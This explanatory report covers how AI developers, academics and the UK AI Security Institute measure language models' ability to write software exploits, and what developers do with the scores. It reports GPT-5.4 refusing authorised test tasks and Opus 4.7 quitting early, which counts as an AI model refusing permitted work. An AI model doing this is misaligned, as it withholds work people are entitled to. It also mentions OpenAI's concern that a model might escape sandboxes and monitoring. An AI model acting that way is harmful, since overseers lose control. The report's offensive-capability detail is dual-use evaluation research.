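# Measuring how well language models write software exploits, and what developers do with the results

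## Exploits, vulnerabilities and how models are tested

An exploit is a working program or input that uses a flaw in software, called a vulnerability, to gain access or control that the software should not allow. Criminals and spies write exploits to break into systems, and security researchers write them to show owners what needs fixing. Large language models, the AI systems behind products such as ChatGPT and Claude, can now do part of this work. With suitable tools, a model can read a program's source code, run the program, look at the result and try again without human help.

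AI developers and governments test how well each new generation of models writes exploits. Many of the published results come from Anthropic, which makes the Claude models; OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT; university groups that build public tests; and the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that has evaluated leading models since November 2023. The percentage scores are easy to misread because they depend on how far the test goes along the path from flaw to attack, and on the tools, hints and number of tries the testers allowed.

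### From a flaw to an attack

Suppose a company's mailroom has a machine that sorts parcels by the size printed on the label, without measuring the parcels themselves. The missing check is a vulnerability, because anyone can jam the belt by posting a large parcel with a small label. The jam shows that the flaw exists, but it doesn't let the sender take anything from inside the building. In software, the equivalent of the jam is a crash, and the input that causes it is called a proof of concept.

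An attacker who can crash a program with oversized input gains partial control if the input can also make a specific change, such as replacing a chosen value in the program's memory with another. Most ways of crashing a program don't allow this. If the attacker can use the flaw to run any instructions they choose inside the program, they have arbitrary code execution.

A mitigation is a built-in defence that makes a vulnerability harder to exploit. Some mitigations shuffle where a program keeps things in memory, so that an attacker can't easily predict their locations. Another kind, called a sandbox, isolates part of a program from the rest. *Measuring LLMs’ ability to develop exploits* (Cheng, Lucas and colleagues, 2026) describes the sandbox in V8, the component of the Chrome browser that runs the code of web pages. This sandbox walls off the memory that holds a page's objects, to keep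 a flaw in V8 from giving an attacker access to the rest of the browser. To take over the whole computer, an attacker has to get past every such defence, often using a separate vulnerability for each, and make the steps work in order.

The steps get harder because fewer outcomes count as success. Almost any malfunction is enough for a crash. Taking control requires one particular malfunction out of many, and a full attack requires several in sequence, each of which has to leave the program running for the next. Reliability also matters because, as Cheng and colleagues point out, an attacker may get only one chance to use an exploit on a real target. An exploit that works only occasionally can therefore be useless in practice.

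Much of the confusion about AI results comes from conflating proofs of concept with exploits. A proof of concept shows that someone can reach a flaw, but not that an attacker could use it to do harm. People in the field use the terms loosely, and even Anthropic's system card (the safety and capability report that accompanies a model) for its 2026 model Claude Mythos Preview refers to "working proof-of-concept exploits". Finding a vulnerability is another separate skill. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026), a review of public evidence by a research group that tracks AI progress, finds that models have not advanced equally in discovering vulnerabilities and developing exploits, and that an attacker needs both abilities.

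An exploit's usefulness depends on timing. A zero-day is a vulnerability still unknown to the software's maintainers, so no fix exists. An N-day is already public, but some users have not yet patched it. The patch gap is the time between when a fix is published and when users install it. *CyberGym* (Wang, Shi and colleagues, 2025) reports that this period is dangerous because attackers routinely study patches to work out what was wrong, then attack systems that lack them. A model that never found a new flaw could still do damage if it turned published fixes into exploits faster than users installed them.

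### Four kinds of test

Capture-the-flag puzzles come from long-running competitions between people. The solver has to find and exploit a weakness in a small, purpose-built system to retrieve a secret string, the flag. Benchmarks built from known vulnerabilities use real programs. The tester gives the model an old version with a flaw that the maintainers have since fixed, and asks it to produce a crash or an exploit. A cyber range is a simulated computer network in which a model attempts a whole attack, moving from machine to machine. Testers can also have a model search current software for new flaws. People then have to confirm anything it finds and report it to the maintainers.

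Puzzles are the easiest of these tests to grade but the least realistic. Searching current software is realistic, but there are no known answers to grade against, and the search is hard to repeat for the next model. *Cyber-Capable AI Agents* (2026) compares the main benchmarks and treats them as complementary evidence with no common scale. It warns against reading any of them as an estimate of how likely real AI-driven attacks are.

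Capture-the-flag puzzles also vary widely in difficulty, so whether a model can solve them depends on the contest. During 2025 Anthropic entered Claude in seven competitions meant mainly for people, partly because new puzzles cannot have appeared in a model's training data. That spring, Claude placed 297th of 10,460 teams in PicoCTF, a contest for high-school students, but solved nothing in PlaidCTF or the qualifier for DEF CON, two of the hardest events.

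### What changes a score

A language model on its own only produces text. Software called a scaffold lets it use tools and work through many steps, and a better scaffold can raise a score with no change to the model. The UK AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* describes two weeks of concentrated work on one scaffold, after which the same model gained nearly 10 percentage points on the institute's development tasks. The improved scaffold also reached a 25% success rate with about 13% of the tokens (the units of text a model reads and writes) that the original needed.

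More tools do not help every model. In *Cybench*, Zhang, Perry and colleagues (2024) gave two models a fuller command-line interface and took the best of three attempts. GPT-4o's success rate fell from 17.5% to 10%, while Claude 3.5 Sonnet's rose from 17.5% to 20%, a gain of one task out of 40. They suggest that the extra freedom also added complexity, which can hinder a model.

The token budget caps how much text a model may read and write in one attempt. Budgets have become much larger. Zhang and colleagues stopped their agents after 15 steps in runs without hints, whereas the UK AI Security Institute allowed 2.5 million tokens per attempt in its scaffold experiment. Scores also depend on how much reasoning testers allow before each action. Wang and colleagues found that GPT-5 solved 7.7% of a sample of CyberGym tasks with minimal reasoning and 22.0% with high reasoning. If a model is still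 improving when it reaches the cap, its score is a lower bound on its ability. Anthropic reports that external testers reached this conclusion about Claude Mythos Preview in 2026.

A benchmark can test models at several levels of difficulty by varying the hints it provides. CyberGym has four levels. At the lowest, the model gets only the source code, and GPT-4.1 produced the intended crash in 3.5% of cases. Adding a short description of the flaw, which is the standard setting, raised this to roughly 9%. The higher levels add the location of the crash and then the fix itself, and scores rise again. Cybench provides hints by splitting a puzzle into smaller questions.

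Safeguards are the refusals, monitoring and account controls meant to stop misuse of a deployed model. Testers leave them on to estimate what an ordinary user could obtain, and turn them off to estimate what the model can do. The two estimates can differ because a refusal usually counts as a failure. Careful testers therefore check the test records for refusals. Anthropic did this for Claude Opus 4.5 and saw no loss of performance from refusals. Caution can also lower a score when the model doesn't refuse. OpenAI's o4-mini did poorly on CyberGym partly because it kept stopping to ask the user for confirmation, and no user was there to answer.

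### One attempt or ten

The number of attempts allowed can change a model's reported score more than any other setting. One example is Cybench, a set of 40 professional-level puzzles from four competitions. Zhang and colleagues graded each puzzle's difficulty by how long the fastest human team took to solve it, which ranged from 2 minutes to 24 hours and 54 minutes. In 2024, the best model solved 17.5% of the puzzles in a single attempt without hints, and no model solved a puzzle that had taken the fastest team longer than 11 minutes.

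A year later, Anthropic's *Building AI for cyber defenders* (2025) reported scores of 35.9% for Claude Sonnet 3.7, released in February 2025, and 76.5% for Claude Sonnet 4.5, released about seven months later and trained partly for defensive security work. Both scores are pass@10, which counts a task as solved if at least one of ten attempts succeeds.

Scores are lower with one attempt. Anthropic later reported a single-attempt score of 60% for Sonnet 4.5, while the public Cybench leaderboard, which TakeoverBench reproduces, shows 20% for Sonnet 3.7. The comparison is rough because the scaffolds differ and Anthropic left out a few tasks that it could not run. Still, Sonnet 4.5 scores about twice as high as Sonnet 3.7 with ten attempts and about three times as high with one, so the choice of measure affects how large the improvement appears.

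The measured share of tasks solved within *k* attempts is far below 1 − (1 − *p*)^*k*, which is what it would be if a model had the same chance *p* of success on every task and each attempt were independent of the others.

| Model and test | One attempt | Repeated attempts | Coin-toss prediction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 3.7, Cybench | 20% | 35.9% (10 attempts) | 89% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5, Cybench | 60% | 76.5% (10 attempts) | over 99% |
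| Claude Sonnet 4.5, CyberGym | 28.9% | 66.7% (30 attempts) | over 99% |

The formula fails because some tasks are harder for the model than others, and the model doesn't change between attempts. Each attempt starts with the same knowledge, tools and weaknesses, so a failure is evidence that the next attempt will fail too. In the extreme case, a model that always solves six puzzles out of ten and never solves the other four scores 60% whether it gets one attempt or a thousand. Sonnet 4.5's results on Cybench were fairly close to this. Allowing ten attempts instead of one raised its score by about 16 points, and Anthropic's *Claude Sonnet 4.5 System Card* reports a score of just over 80% with thirty.

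On CyberGym, by contrast, thirty attempts more than doubled the score, although Anthropic also removed the limit of $2 per attempt that applied to the single-attempt figure. The model could evidently solve many of those tasks, but not reliably.

The right measure depends on the use. Anthropic argues for repeated attempts because a motivated attacker would not stop at one, and thirty attempts at a CyberGym task cost only about $45. This reasoning holds for an attacker who can practise on a private copy of the program, but less well where each failed attempt might alert the defender. Developers have not settled on one rule. Epoch AI notes that OpenAI reports success within 12 attempts on its own puzzle set. The UK institute reports the average for a single attempt, so the two sets of percentages are not directly comparable.

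### Why puzzles and crashes stopped being enough

CyberGym was the more realistic of the two tests. Its 1,507 tasks come from real vulnerabilities in 188 open-source projects, and the median task has nearly 400,000 lines of code. The model has to write an input that crashes the program before the fix but not after it, which shows that the input triggered the intended flaw. Wang and colleagues cite an estimate that a human expert needs about five hours to reproduce a known vulnerability from a public report. In 2025 they tested eleven models on the full set, nearly all with extended reasoning off or at a minimum. The best, Claude Sonnet 4, succeeded on 17.9% of the tasks. Sonnet 4.5 reached 28.9% later that year, but it used Anthropic's own scaffold, which probably accounts for some of the gain.

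Those scores are now out of date. In April 2026 Anthropic reported that Claude Mythos Preview had solved every Cybench puzzle it tried on all ten attempts, and had reproduced 83% of the CyberGym vulnerabilities with one attempt at each. Anthropic called Cybench "no longer sufficiently informative" about leading models. The benchmark is saturated, meaning that models score so high that it no longer separates them.

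Scores on a test can stop rising well short of 100% because of defects in the test itself. Epoch AI found that about 5% of CyberGym's descriptions are too vague to identify the intended flaw. It suspected that the highest achievable score is even lower than the 95% this implies, since leading models crash the program more than 95% of the time if any flaw counts. Anthropic discovered that the grading on Cybench had marked some correct answers as wrong, and revised its earlier results. Near the top of either scale, a difference of a few points may be due to the grading as much as to the models' abilities.

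The larger problem is how little the two tests require, which better grading would not have changed. A Cybench puzzle requires an exploit, but typically a self-contained one against a small target. CyberGym uses full-sized software but only requires the model to cause a crash; Wang and colleagues left exploitation to future work. Its successor, *CyberGym-E2E* (Shi, Rheem and colleagues, 2026), is built from 920 vulnerabilities and adds discovery and repair, but still doesn't require the model to take control of the program. Other 2026 benchmarks do test exploitation. One of them, ExploitGym, gives the model a crashing input and requires it to turn that into a working exploit.

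## Why developers track exploit writing

Testers moved on from crashes to working exploits because a vulnerability does little harm until someone exploits it. Cheng and colleagues write that when Anthropic tested Claude Mythos Preview in early 2026, their main concern was the model's ability to turn flaws into the components of an exploit and join those components into a complete attack, more than its skill at finding flaws. They name this ability as one of the main reasons Anthropic released the model only to approved organisations.

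Developing exploits has also taken time and rare skill. *A Framework for Evaluating Emerging Cyberattack Capabilities of AI* (Rodriguez, Popa and colleagues, 2025), a Google DeepMind paper, argues that the main danger of AI in this field is that it could make such work far quicker and easier. Finding vulnerabilities and developing exploits were among the stages that limited complex attacks to well-funded groups. Anthropic says that for N-days, exploit development has historically been the step most limited by a shortage of experts. It cites a 2020 analysis by the security firm Mandiant in which 16 of 25 vulnerabilities took a month or more to exploit. Attackers still have to find targets, deliver the exploit and avoid detection, so making exploits easier to develop removes one of several obstacles.

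OpenAI also has a reason related to its own safety work. In its policy on dangerous capabilities, the *Preparedness Framework* (2025), OpenAI considers how its ability to track every other risk could be undermined if a model can act alone for long periods and get past the sandboxes and monitoring around it. A developer therefore needs to know how well a model writes exploits before trusting the barriers used in all its other tests.

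### Warning, safeguards and time to prepare

Developers also hope that a rising score will alert them before a model becomes dangerous. Under its *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), Google DeepMind sets an alert threshold below each level of ability it considers dangerous, meant to show when a model might reach that level before the next full assessment. The gap between the threshold and the dangerous level is a safety buffer. If progress speeds up and the buffer looks too small, the company may test more often or move the threshold. In April 2026 it added a set of lower levels to catch some risks sooner, but it did not add any for cyberattacks.

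Testing is especially important because developers can't infer this ability from their training plans. Carlini, Cheng and colleagues (2026) report in *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities* that Anthropic did not explicitly train the model to write exploits. They attribute the skill to general improvements in coding, reasoning and working without supervision, which every leading developer is pursuing.

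Results also help a developer decide which safeguards a model needs. OpenAI requires strong protections before it deploys a model at the level it calls High, and protections during development for a model at the next level, Critical. It applied this rule in August 2026, when it announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* that it could not rule out the Critical level for Astra, a then-unreleased model, and that it was tightening security and pausing work that did not meet the new requirements.

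Using results to choose defences outside the company is harder. In *Evaluating potential cybersecurity threats of advanced AI*, Flynn, Rodriguez and Popa (2025) want evaluations to show security teams which defences to build first. Yet Rodriguez and colleagues concede that a score alone can't do this, since a hospital or a bank can't work out what to buy from a model's success at a puzzle. They propose to estimate how much AI lowers the cost of each stage of an attack, using a fixed set of seven common types of attack. They chose these after analysing more than 12,000 real attempts to use AI in cyberattacks.

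The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) says in *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* that it tracks progress in AI cyber capability to help governments prepare, and that it works with bodies such as the National Cyber Security Centre, which advises British businesses. Anthropic wanted to give the makers of important software a head start, so its *Project Glasswing* (2026) gave Mythos Preview to large technology companies and over 40 other organisations to find and fix flaws in their own systems before similar models became common.

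Law now covers some of this work. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* cites California's frontier AI law and the European Union's code of practice, under which the company documents how it assesses catastrophic or systemic risks.

Cheng and colleagues add that misjudging a model can do more harm as the model becomes more capable. Underestimating a weak model matters little because it could not do much damage anyway. Underestimating a model that can break into widely used software could lead a developer to release it without adequate protection. Overestimating a model can also do harm, since it may keep a useful tool from defenders. In the system card for Mythos Preview, Anthropic disclosed that it had found oversights late in its evaluations that had put it at risk of underestimating what its models could do. It also acknowledged that its conclusions about capabilities increasingly depended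 on subjective judgment.

### How much warning there was in 2026

Readers can check the early-warning argument against Anthropic's publications from the spring of 2026. On 6 March, Ben Asher, Lucas and colleagues (2026), in *Reverse engineering Claude's CVE-2026-2796 exploit*, described an exploit that Claude Opus 4.6 had written for a flaw in the Firefox browser. The model succeeded on only two vulnerabilities in hundreds of tries, against a stripped-down part of the browser that lacked some of its usual defences. Five other Claude models failed completely. Ben Asher and colleagues called the result "an important early warning sign" and urged software developers to use the time available to secure their code.

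On 7 April, 32 days later, Anthropic announced Mythos Preview, which routinely wrote working exploits in the same experiment. A month is very little time for software makers to find flaws, write and test fixes, and wait for users to install them.

Even 32 days overstates the notice the warning gave, because the more capable model already existed when the warning appeared. According to its system card, Anthropic first used an early version internally on 24 February, ten days before the post about Opus 4.6. It is unclear how much the company knew by 6 March about that version's ability to write exploits. Carlini and colleagues describe their findings as the work of "the past month", which suggests that serious security testing began at about the time of the warning. The warning may well have been sincere, but Anthropic had already created the risk internally.

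Defenders had more time if we count to the date when attackers could get such a model, since Anthropic did not offer Mythos Preview to the public. Many of its partners had used the model for several weeks before the April announcement. In May, Cheng and colleagues predicted that models of similar ability would become widely available within 6 to 12 months. On that estimate, defenders had roughly 8 to 14 months from the March post. But most of that time came from Anthropic's decision to restrict the model, which the company could have made without any earlier warning sign.

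The warning was short partly because the test gave credit only for a complete exploit. The other Claude models therefore all scored zero, including any that had come close. Without other nonzero scores for comparison, one result slightly above zero could not show how steeply scores would rise. A test that gives credit for intermediate steps should reveal progress sooner.

AISI had been testing models for longer. It began in 2023 with simple questions to chatbots, according to its April 2026 evaluation of Mythos Preview, excerpted in OODA Loop's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*. The institute later estimated time horizons, meaning the length of task, in human expert time, that a model completes at a stated success rate. In November 2025 it estimated that this length was doubling every eight months, and by February 2026 its estimate was 4.7 months. Over a year,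 the slower rate implies nearly a threefold increase and the faster one nearly a sixfold increase, a difference that matters for planning. Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 then exceeded both trends.

AISI's work therefore showed the direction of change at least five months in advance, but it underestimated the speed each time. The February figure was also an internal estimate, which limited its use to anyone outside government. Both figures came from self-contained exercises, so even an accurate trend could not have predicted when a model would be able to exploit a modern browser. AISI cautions that its evidence doesn't show when AI will reach any particular threshold.

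OpenAI gave the most specific public notice on 10 December 2025, almost four months before the Mythos announcement. Its *Strengthening cyber resilience as AI capabilities advance* (2025) reported that scores on capture-the-flag puzzles had risen from 27% for GPT-5 in August to 76% for GPT-5.1-Codex-Max in November. The company said it would plan as though each new model could reach its High level, which it described as including working zero-day exploits against well-defended systems. Because the puzzles are a much easier test than browser exploits, scores on them had risen early enough to support a forecast.

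Some observers think no one should have needed a warning in March. In *The AI Security Landscape*, his testimony to a US House subcommittee, Meserole (2026) argued that the new models were in line with long-term trends. He testified as head of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose members include Anthropic, OpenAI and Google. He cited an early 2025 forecast that the best score on SWE-bench Verified, a test of software engineering, would reach 87% a year later. The leading models at the start of 2026 scored around 80%, and Mythos Preview scored 93%. He also pointed out that AI systems had been finding real vulnerabilities since 2024. *Mythos and the Evolving Cyber Landscape*, from IAPS, a policy institute that wants urgent government action, also notes sophisticated cyber capabilities throughout 2025 and a jump with Opus 4.6 in February 2026.

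Meserole's examples cover writing code and finding flaws, where progress was fairly steady, but not exploiting flaws, where the change was abrupt. His point that policymakers knew little about the trend is stronger, because a forecast is useful only if the people who need to act on it have seen it.

### Marketing and self-grading

A company that says its product is dangerously capable is also advertising that product. In a personal blog post, *Highlights from the Claude Mythos Preview System Card*, Molyneux suggested that Anthropic might be creating scarcity to build demand for a later release, once it had enough computing power. The suspicion is reasonable because Anthropic said its safety policy did not require it to withhold the model, and it planned to charge Glasswing participants once their free credits ran out.

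Anthropic's evidence was also hard to check at first. Carlini and colleagues wrote that they could not responsibly publish details of over 99% of the vulnerabilities they had found, because these were still unpatched. For some of them, they instead published a cryptographic hash, a short string that is computed from a document and changes if the text is altered. Once Anthropic releases the document, readers can use the hash to confirm that it existed in April. Until then, they cannot tell from the hash whether the flaw is serious. Anthropic promised to release each document within 135 days after reporting the flaw to the affected party.

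AISI's results are a better answer to the charge of hype, because the institute ran its own tests and sells no models. It found that Mythos Preview was a step up from earlier models in a field that was already advancing fast. ARY News' *Anthropic Claude Mythos cyber capabilities advance rapidly in new AISI tests* used this assessment to temper claims at both extremes and concluded that the truth probably lay between marketing and a major shift. AISI's simulated company networks were small and undefended, so the results don't show how the model would do against a well-protected target. But they make it implausible that Anthropic invented the improvement. The company may still have hoped to profit from the publicity, since accurate results can also serve as advertising.

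Published scores might also help attackers choose a model, but attackers are already trying the models themselves, as the 12,000 attempts that Rodriguez and colleagues analysed show. If developers kept their scores secret, attackers could still learn a public model's strengths by using it, while most defenders would not know what to expect. Detailed accounts of individual exploits are riskier than scores, so Anthropic withholds the details of unpatched flaws.

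A more serious problem is that the developer usually chooses the test, the scaffold and the number of attempts, then decides what the result means. A newsletter review, *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, welcomes several of the company's April 2026 changes but criticises the framework for relying on internal judgment with limited external accountability. The same objection applies to any policy under which a company decides for itself whether its model has crossed a threshold.

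A high score may attract customers, but it can also oblige the developer to adopt costly protections. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) reports that stricter security brought "great cost and delays" to the company's research. OpenAI paused one kind of training on its latest models for two weeks and estimated that monitoring added roughly 20% to the computing needed for the monitored work. A developer facing such costs and delays has a motive to find that its model falls just short of the threshold for these protections. Readers therefore can't correct for bias simply by assuming that a model's true ability is lower than the published result.

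### What a focus on offence leaves out

Attacks are easier to grade than defences. A grader can confirm that an exploit works by running it, but a patch that stops one attack may leave similar attacks open or break the program. Gonzalez-Pumariega, Jagannath and colleagues (2026) argue in *CWE-bench* that easier grading has let tests of offence multiply while tests of defence lag behind. They consider defence harder because an attacker needs only one vulnerability, while a defender has to fix them all.

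Their benchmark, published in November 2026, contains 250 tasks in eight programming languages. For each task, they inserted new vulnerabilities into a real open-source project. The model gets the code and a description of the threats the system faces, but isn't told the type, location or number of the flaws. It has one hour to find and repair them. A repair passes only if the test exploits now fail and the program still works as it did before, so a model can't succeed by switching off the vulnerable feature.

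Gonzalez-Pumariega and colleagues tested eleven models. Claude Opus 5.5 scored highest, completing 67% of the repair tasks on an average attempt and 79% within four attempts. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash reached 58% and cost about 4 cents per attempt, compared with $1.85 for Opus 5.5. Even small projects can afford routine checks at the lower price. The best model varied by class of weakness, and all eleven models failed the same 20 tasks.

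The benchmark shows that defence can be measured. To find out whether models defend worse than they attack, researchers would also have to test the same models on exploiting the same flaws under the same conditions. Refusals count as failures in this benchmark too, so safeguards against attackers could lower a model's score for defensive work.

Developers can reply that attack and defence draw on the same skills. Carlini and colleagues say the same improvements made Mythos Preview better at both exploiting and patching vulnerabilities. But the two abilities don't necessarily advance together. In March 2026 Anthropic considered Opus 4.6 far better at finding and fixing flaws than at exploiting them, and a month later it had a model that did both well. A repair score from March would have been a poor guide to exploitation in April, and exploitation scores are no better for predicting repair.

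Developers have also tested models on defence. In two of the competitions that Anthropic entered in 2025, Claude had to protect a network from human attackers. It placed 10th of 28 teams in a regional qualifier and 6th of 9 in the regional final. Gonzalez-Pumariega and colleagues compare CWE-bench with seven other recent tests of repair. Testing models on current software can also help defenders directly. Yet by 7 April maintainers had patched almost none of the potential vulnerabilities that Anthropic had found with Mythos Preview, partly because people had to check each serious report before sending it. When vulnerabilities are found much faster than they are patched, it becomes more valuable to know how much of the repair work models can do.

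Rodriguez and colleagues also argue that evaluators pay too much attention to exploitation and too little to other parts of an attack, such as gathering information, avoiding detection and keeping access to a compromised system. In early 2025 they tested an experimental version of Gemini 2.0 Flash on 50 challenges drawn from all stages of an attack. It solved 11, and they concluded that models at that time mainly helped attackers work faster and at larger scale. Their conclusion about ability is out of date, but a model that makes the other stages easier could still increase the number of attacks without writing any new exploits.

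### Outside testers and public benchmarks

Independent testing is the usual remedy proposed for self-grading, and developers support it. In December 2025, OpenAI said it hoped independent evaluations would help build a shared understanding of what models can do. Cheng and colleagues call for more public benchmarks by security experts. With a public benchmark, researchers can test models from different companies under the same rules and check the grading for mistakes.

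Public tests become less useful over time, however, as Cybench did. Carlini and colleagues turned to searching for zero-days partly for that reason, and partly because they could not always tell whether a model had worked out an answer or memorized it. Private tests reduce the risk of memorization. Rodriguez and colleagues used unpublished challenges from an outside company, Pattern Labs, but other researchers can't inspect them. CWE-bench is a compromise, with 100 public tasks and 150 private ones.

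Outsiders need access to a model to run any kind of test on it, and only the developer can grant access to an unreleased model. Sometimes the developer runs the test instead. Anthropic ran the Claude models on ExploitBench, an exploit-writing benchmark created by researchers at Carnegie Mellon University and the security company Bugcrowd. It gave the results and full records to the benchmark's creators, who verified them. This guards against grading errors and cheating by the model, but the creators still had to trust Anthropic to supply complete records. Anthropic also ran its own models on ExploitGym, a benchmark that security researchers from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google had contributed to.

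AISI does its own testing, which is a stronger check, but it can only test the version it receives. After AISI first evaluated Mythos Preview, Anthropic gave it a newer version, which completed both of AISI's simulated attacks on company networks, including one that no model had finished before. The first evaluation therefore understated what a model with the same name could do a few weeks later. Developers also choose who gets early access. In August 2026, OpenAI promised outside tests of Astra to government agencies and "select AI safety organizations". Everyone else had to wait for a public release with safeguards switched on.

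## Benchmarks built from known vulnerabilities

In 2026, researchers built several benchmarks that go further than CyberGym by requiring the model to use an already public vulnerability to gain some control over a program. The benchmarks differ in how much control counts as success and which defences are left on, and a model's score can vary widely between them. Claude Opus 4.6, for example, succeeded on 56% of the Linux tasks in one benchmark and about 0.5% in another.

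### The Firefox test

Anthropic's Firefox test grew out of the experiment in which Opus 4.6 wrote its browser exploit. The model being tested gets a set of crashes that Opus 4.6 found in Firefox 147, sorted into 50 categories, with one category named as a starting point. It works on Firefox's JavaScript engine, which runs the code of web pages. To succeed, its exploit must read a secret file and copy it somewhere else, which code inside the engine should be unable to do. Anthropic leaves out the browser's process sandbox and some other defences, so even a fully successful exploit could not by itself take over a Firefox user's computer.

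The test has 250 trials, with five attempts per category. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos Preview reports full exploits in 0.8% of trials for Opus 4.6 and 72.4% for Mythos Preview. These percentages match the counts from Carlini and colleagues, who found two successes for Opus 4.6 and 181 for Mythos Preview.

The system card also counts partial successes, in which the model controls a value the processor is using but goes no further. With these included, Sonnet 4.6 scored 4.4%, Opus 4.6 15.2% and Mythos Preview 84.0%. In March, Anthropic had listed Sonnet 4.6 among the models that failed completely. Counting partial successes therefore revealed some ability that the earlier count had missed, although few people would have predicted a score of 72.4% from one of 4.4%.

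A high score on this test doesn't show how many different vulnerabilities a model can exploit. As part of the task, the model looks through the crashes and chooses a useful one to develop, so trials that start from different categories can end with the same vulnerability. A model could score well by recognising a few easy ones every time. That would be enough for an attacker, who needs only one working exploit, but it makes the score a poor guide to how a model would do on an unfamiliar flaw.

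Later models have come close to the maximum score on this test. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos 5.1, published in September, reports full exploits in 98.0% of trials, compared with 88.4% for Mythos 5 and 52.4% for Opus 5. If partial successes count, Opus 5 reaches 87.2% and Mythos 5 90.0%, so those two models differ mainly in how often they turn a partial success into a full exploit.

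### ExploitBench and the ladder of steps

The Firefox test has only one intermediate mark. *ExploitBench* (Lee and Brumley, 2026) divides the route from flaw to full control into 16 steps and checks each one automatically. It uses 41 vulnerabilities in Chrome's V8 engine, all reported since the start of 2024. The model gets the source code, several working builds, a short description of the flaw, and the patch that fixed it, but no crashing input. It has 300 turns, each with one round of reasoning and one use of a tool, and it can submit any number of candidate exploits. V8's usual defences, including its sandbox, stay on.

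The steps fall into five tiers. A model has to reach the flawed code, trigger the flaw, gain controlled access to memory inside the V8 sandbox, extend that access beyond the sandbox, and finally run instructions of its choice. Even the top tier is less than a complete attack on a computer, and Cheng and colleagues compare it to taking control of one browser tab.

The table shows on how many of the 41 vulnerabilities each model reached each tier, counting the best of three runs in the main arm of the experiment. The last tier here means arbitrary code execution.

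| Model | Reach the code | Trigger the flaw | Access memory inside sandbox | Get outside sandbox | Run arbitrary code | Average cost per run |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos Preview | 41 | 37 | 35 | 21 | 18 | $204 |
| GPT-5.5 | 41 | 27 | 13 | 2 | 0 | $51 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 40 | 23 | 16 | 0 | 0 | $28 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 41 | 24 | 12 | 0 | 0 | $30 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 40 | 5 | 0 | 0 | 0 | $0.81 |

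The last four models would all score zero on a pass-or-fail test of arbitrary code execution, but the tiers show how far each one got. Haiku 4.5 rarely triggered the flaw, while Gemini 3.1 Pro gained access to memory inside the sandbox on 16 vulnerabilities and got no further. If Gemini's successor learned to get past the sandbox, its pass-or-fail score might jump from zero, but someone who had followed the tiers would know that Gemini 3.1 Pro could already do most of the earlier steps.

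In a second arm, the test software sent the model automatic reminders, such as to keep working if it stopped early. Mythos Preview achieved arbitrary code execution on 16 vulnerabilities with these reminders, and on 21 across the two arms combined. No publicly available model achieved it on any vulnerability in either arm. GPT-5.5 did so on one vulnerability when Lee and Brumley ran it in Codex, OpenAI's own scaffold.

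Lee and Brumley report that Mythos Preview, the strongest model they tested, gained access to memory inside the sandbox on 35 vulnerabilities. It escaped the sandbox on 21 of these and failed to escape on the other 14. Their statement that the model "exhibits no boundary inside the ladder" applies only to the 21 escapes.

Anthropic's in-house OSS-Fuzz test is also graded in steps, and the model must find a flaw in open-source software before exploiting it. According to the September system card, Opus 5, Mythos 5 and Mythos 5.1 all found a flaw in 79% to 80% of trials, but they reached the top grade, control over what the program does next, on 4, 13 and 17 targets respectively. Recording only whether the models found a flaw would have shown almost no difference between them.

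### ExploitGym's two counts

*ExploitGym* (Wang, Schiller and colleagues, 2026) tests a much wider range of software but records only success or failure. The follow-on to CyberGym, it has 898 vulnerabilities: 520 in ordinary open-source programs, 185 in V8 and 193 in the Linux kernel, the core of the operating system. The model gets the source code, the compiled program, a description of the flaw and an input that triggers it, but not the patch. Within two hours, it must run code with privileges it should not have and use them to retrieve a secret flag that the test software generates afresh.

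A correct flag proves that the model broke in, but not which vulnerability it used. Old versions of software often contain several vulnerabilities, and some are easier to exploit than the one the task is meant to test. Wang and colleagues therefore publish two counts. The first includes every captured flag. The second, which they treat as the main result, includes only runs in which an AI judge concludes from the record that the model used the intended vulnerability.

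| Model | Any route | Intended flaw | Intended flaw, defences on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos Preview | 226 | 157 | 45 |
| GPT-5.5 | 210 | 120 | 21 |
| GPT-5.4 | 65 | 54 | 3 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 36 | 15 | 0 |

The stricter count is right for defenders who want to know how serious a particular flaw is, and for researchers who want to compare models on identical tasks. The broader count is a better measure of the danger, because an attacker doesn't care which flaw works. The choice also affects the leader's margin, since Mythos Preview beats GPT-5.5 by 31% on the strict count but by only 8% on the broad one.

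Wang and colleagues regard the unintended successes as a sign of skill. In most of those they examined, the model found a more useful flaw near the intended one and switched to it. In a few, it gave up on the intended flaw and searched the program for others.

The first two columns of results come from programs with standard defences switched off. Wang and colleagues then repeated the successful tasks with the defences on, which gives the last column. The defences stopped 71% of Mythos Preview's exploits, 83% of GPT-5.5's and nearly all of those by weaker models. They are clearly worth having, but they offer less protection against the most capable models. The models might have got past the defences more often with a second or third attempt, so the last column shows a minimum.

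Even with the defences on, benchmarks test models under different conditions. Mythos Preview exploited 17 of 185 V8 vulnerabilities (9%) in ExploitGym with the defences on, and 18 of 41 (44%) in the main arm of ExploitBench. In ExploitBench, the model had the patch and three runs per vulnerability, and the vulnerabilities came from a tracker of V8 exploits. Many of ExploitGym's came from automated crash reports, which often involve flaws that are hard or impossible to exploit.

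Nobody knows how many of the 898 vulnerabilities are exploitable, so the highest achievable score may be far below 100%. Together, the models exploited 239 across all runs, including some with a six-hour limit. Only Mythos Preview, the stronger of the two models given the longer limit, benefited from the extra time. It was still exploiting more vulnerabilities well after two hours, whereas Opus 4.6 stopped improving after about half an hour.

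A model can also score low because it stops early, refuses tasks or is blocked by filters. Opus 4.7 exploited only 7 vulnerabilities, fewer than half as many as its predecessor, Opus 4.6, because it often concluded early that a flaw was unexploitable. It spent an average of 14 minutes on each task, compared with 67 for Opus 4.6. GPT-5.4 refused 36 tasks on safety grounds, even though Wang and colleagues had arranged access without the usual filters. When they turned OpenAI's filters back on for GPT-5.5, the filters blocked 88% of runs before the model had used any tools, and none of the remaining runs made progress towards an exploit.

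### The kernel study

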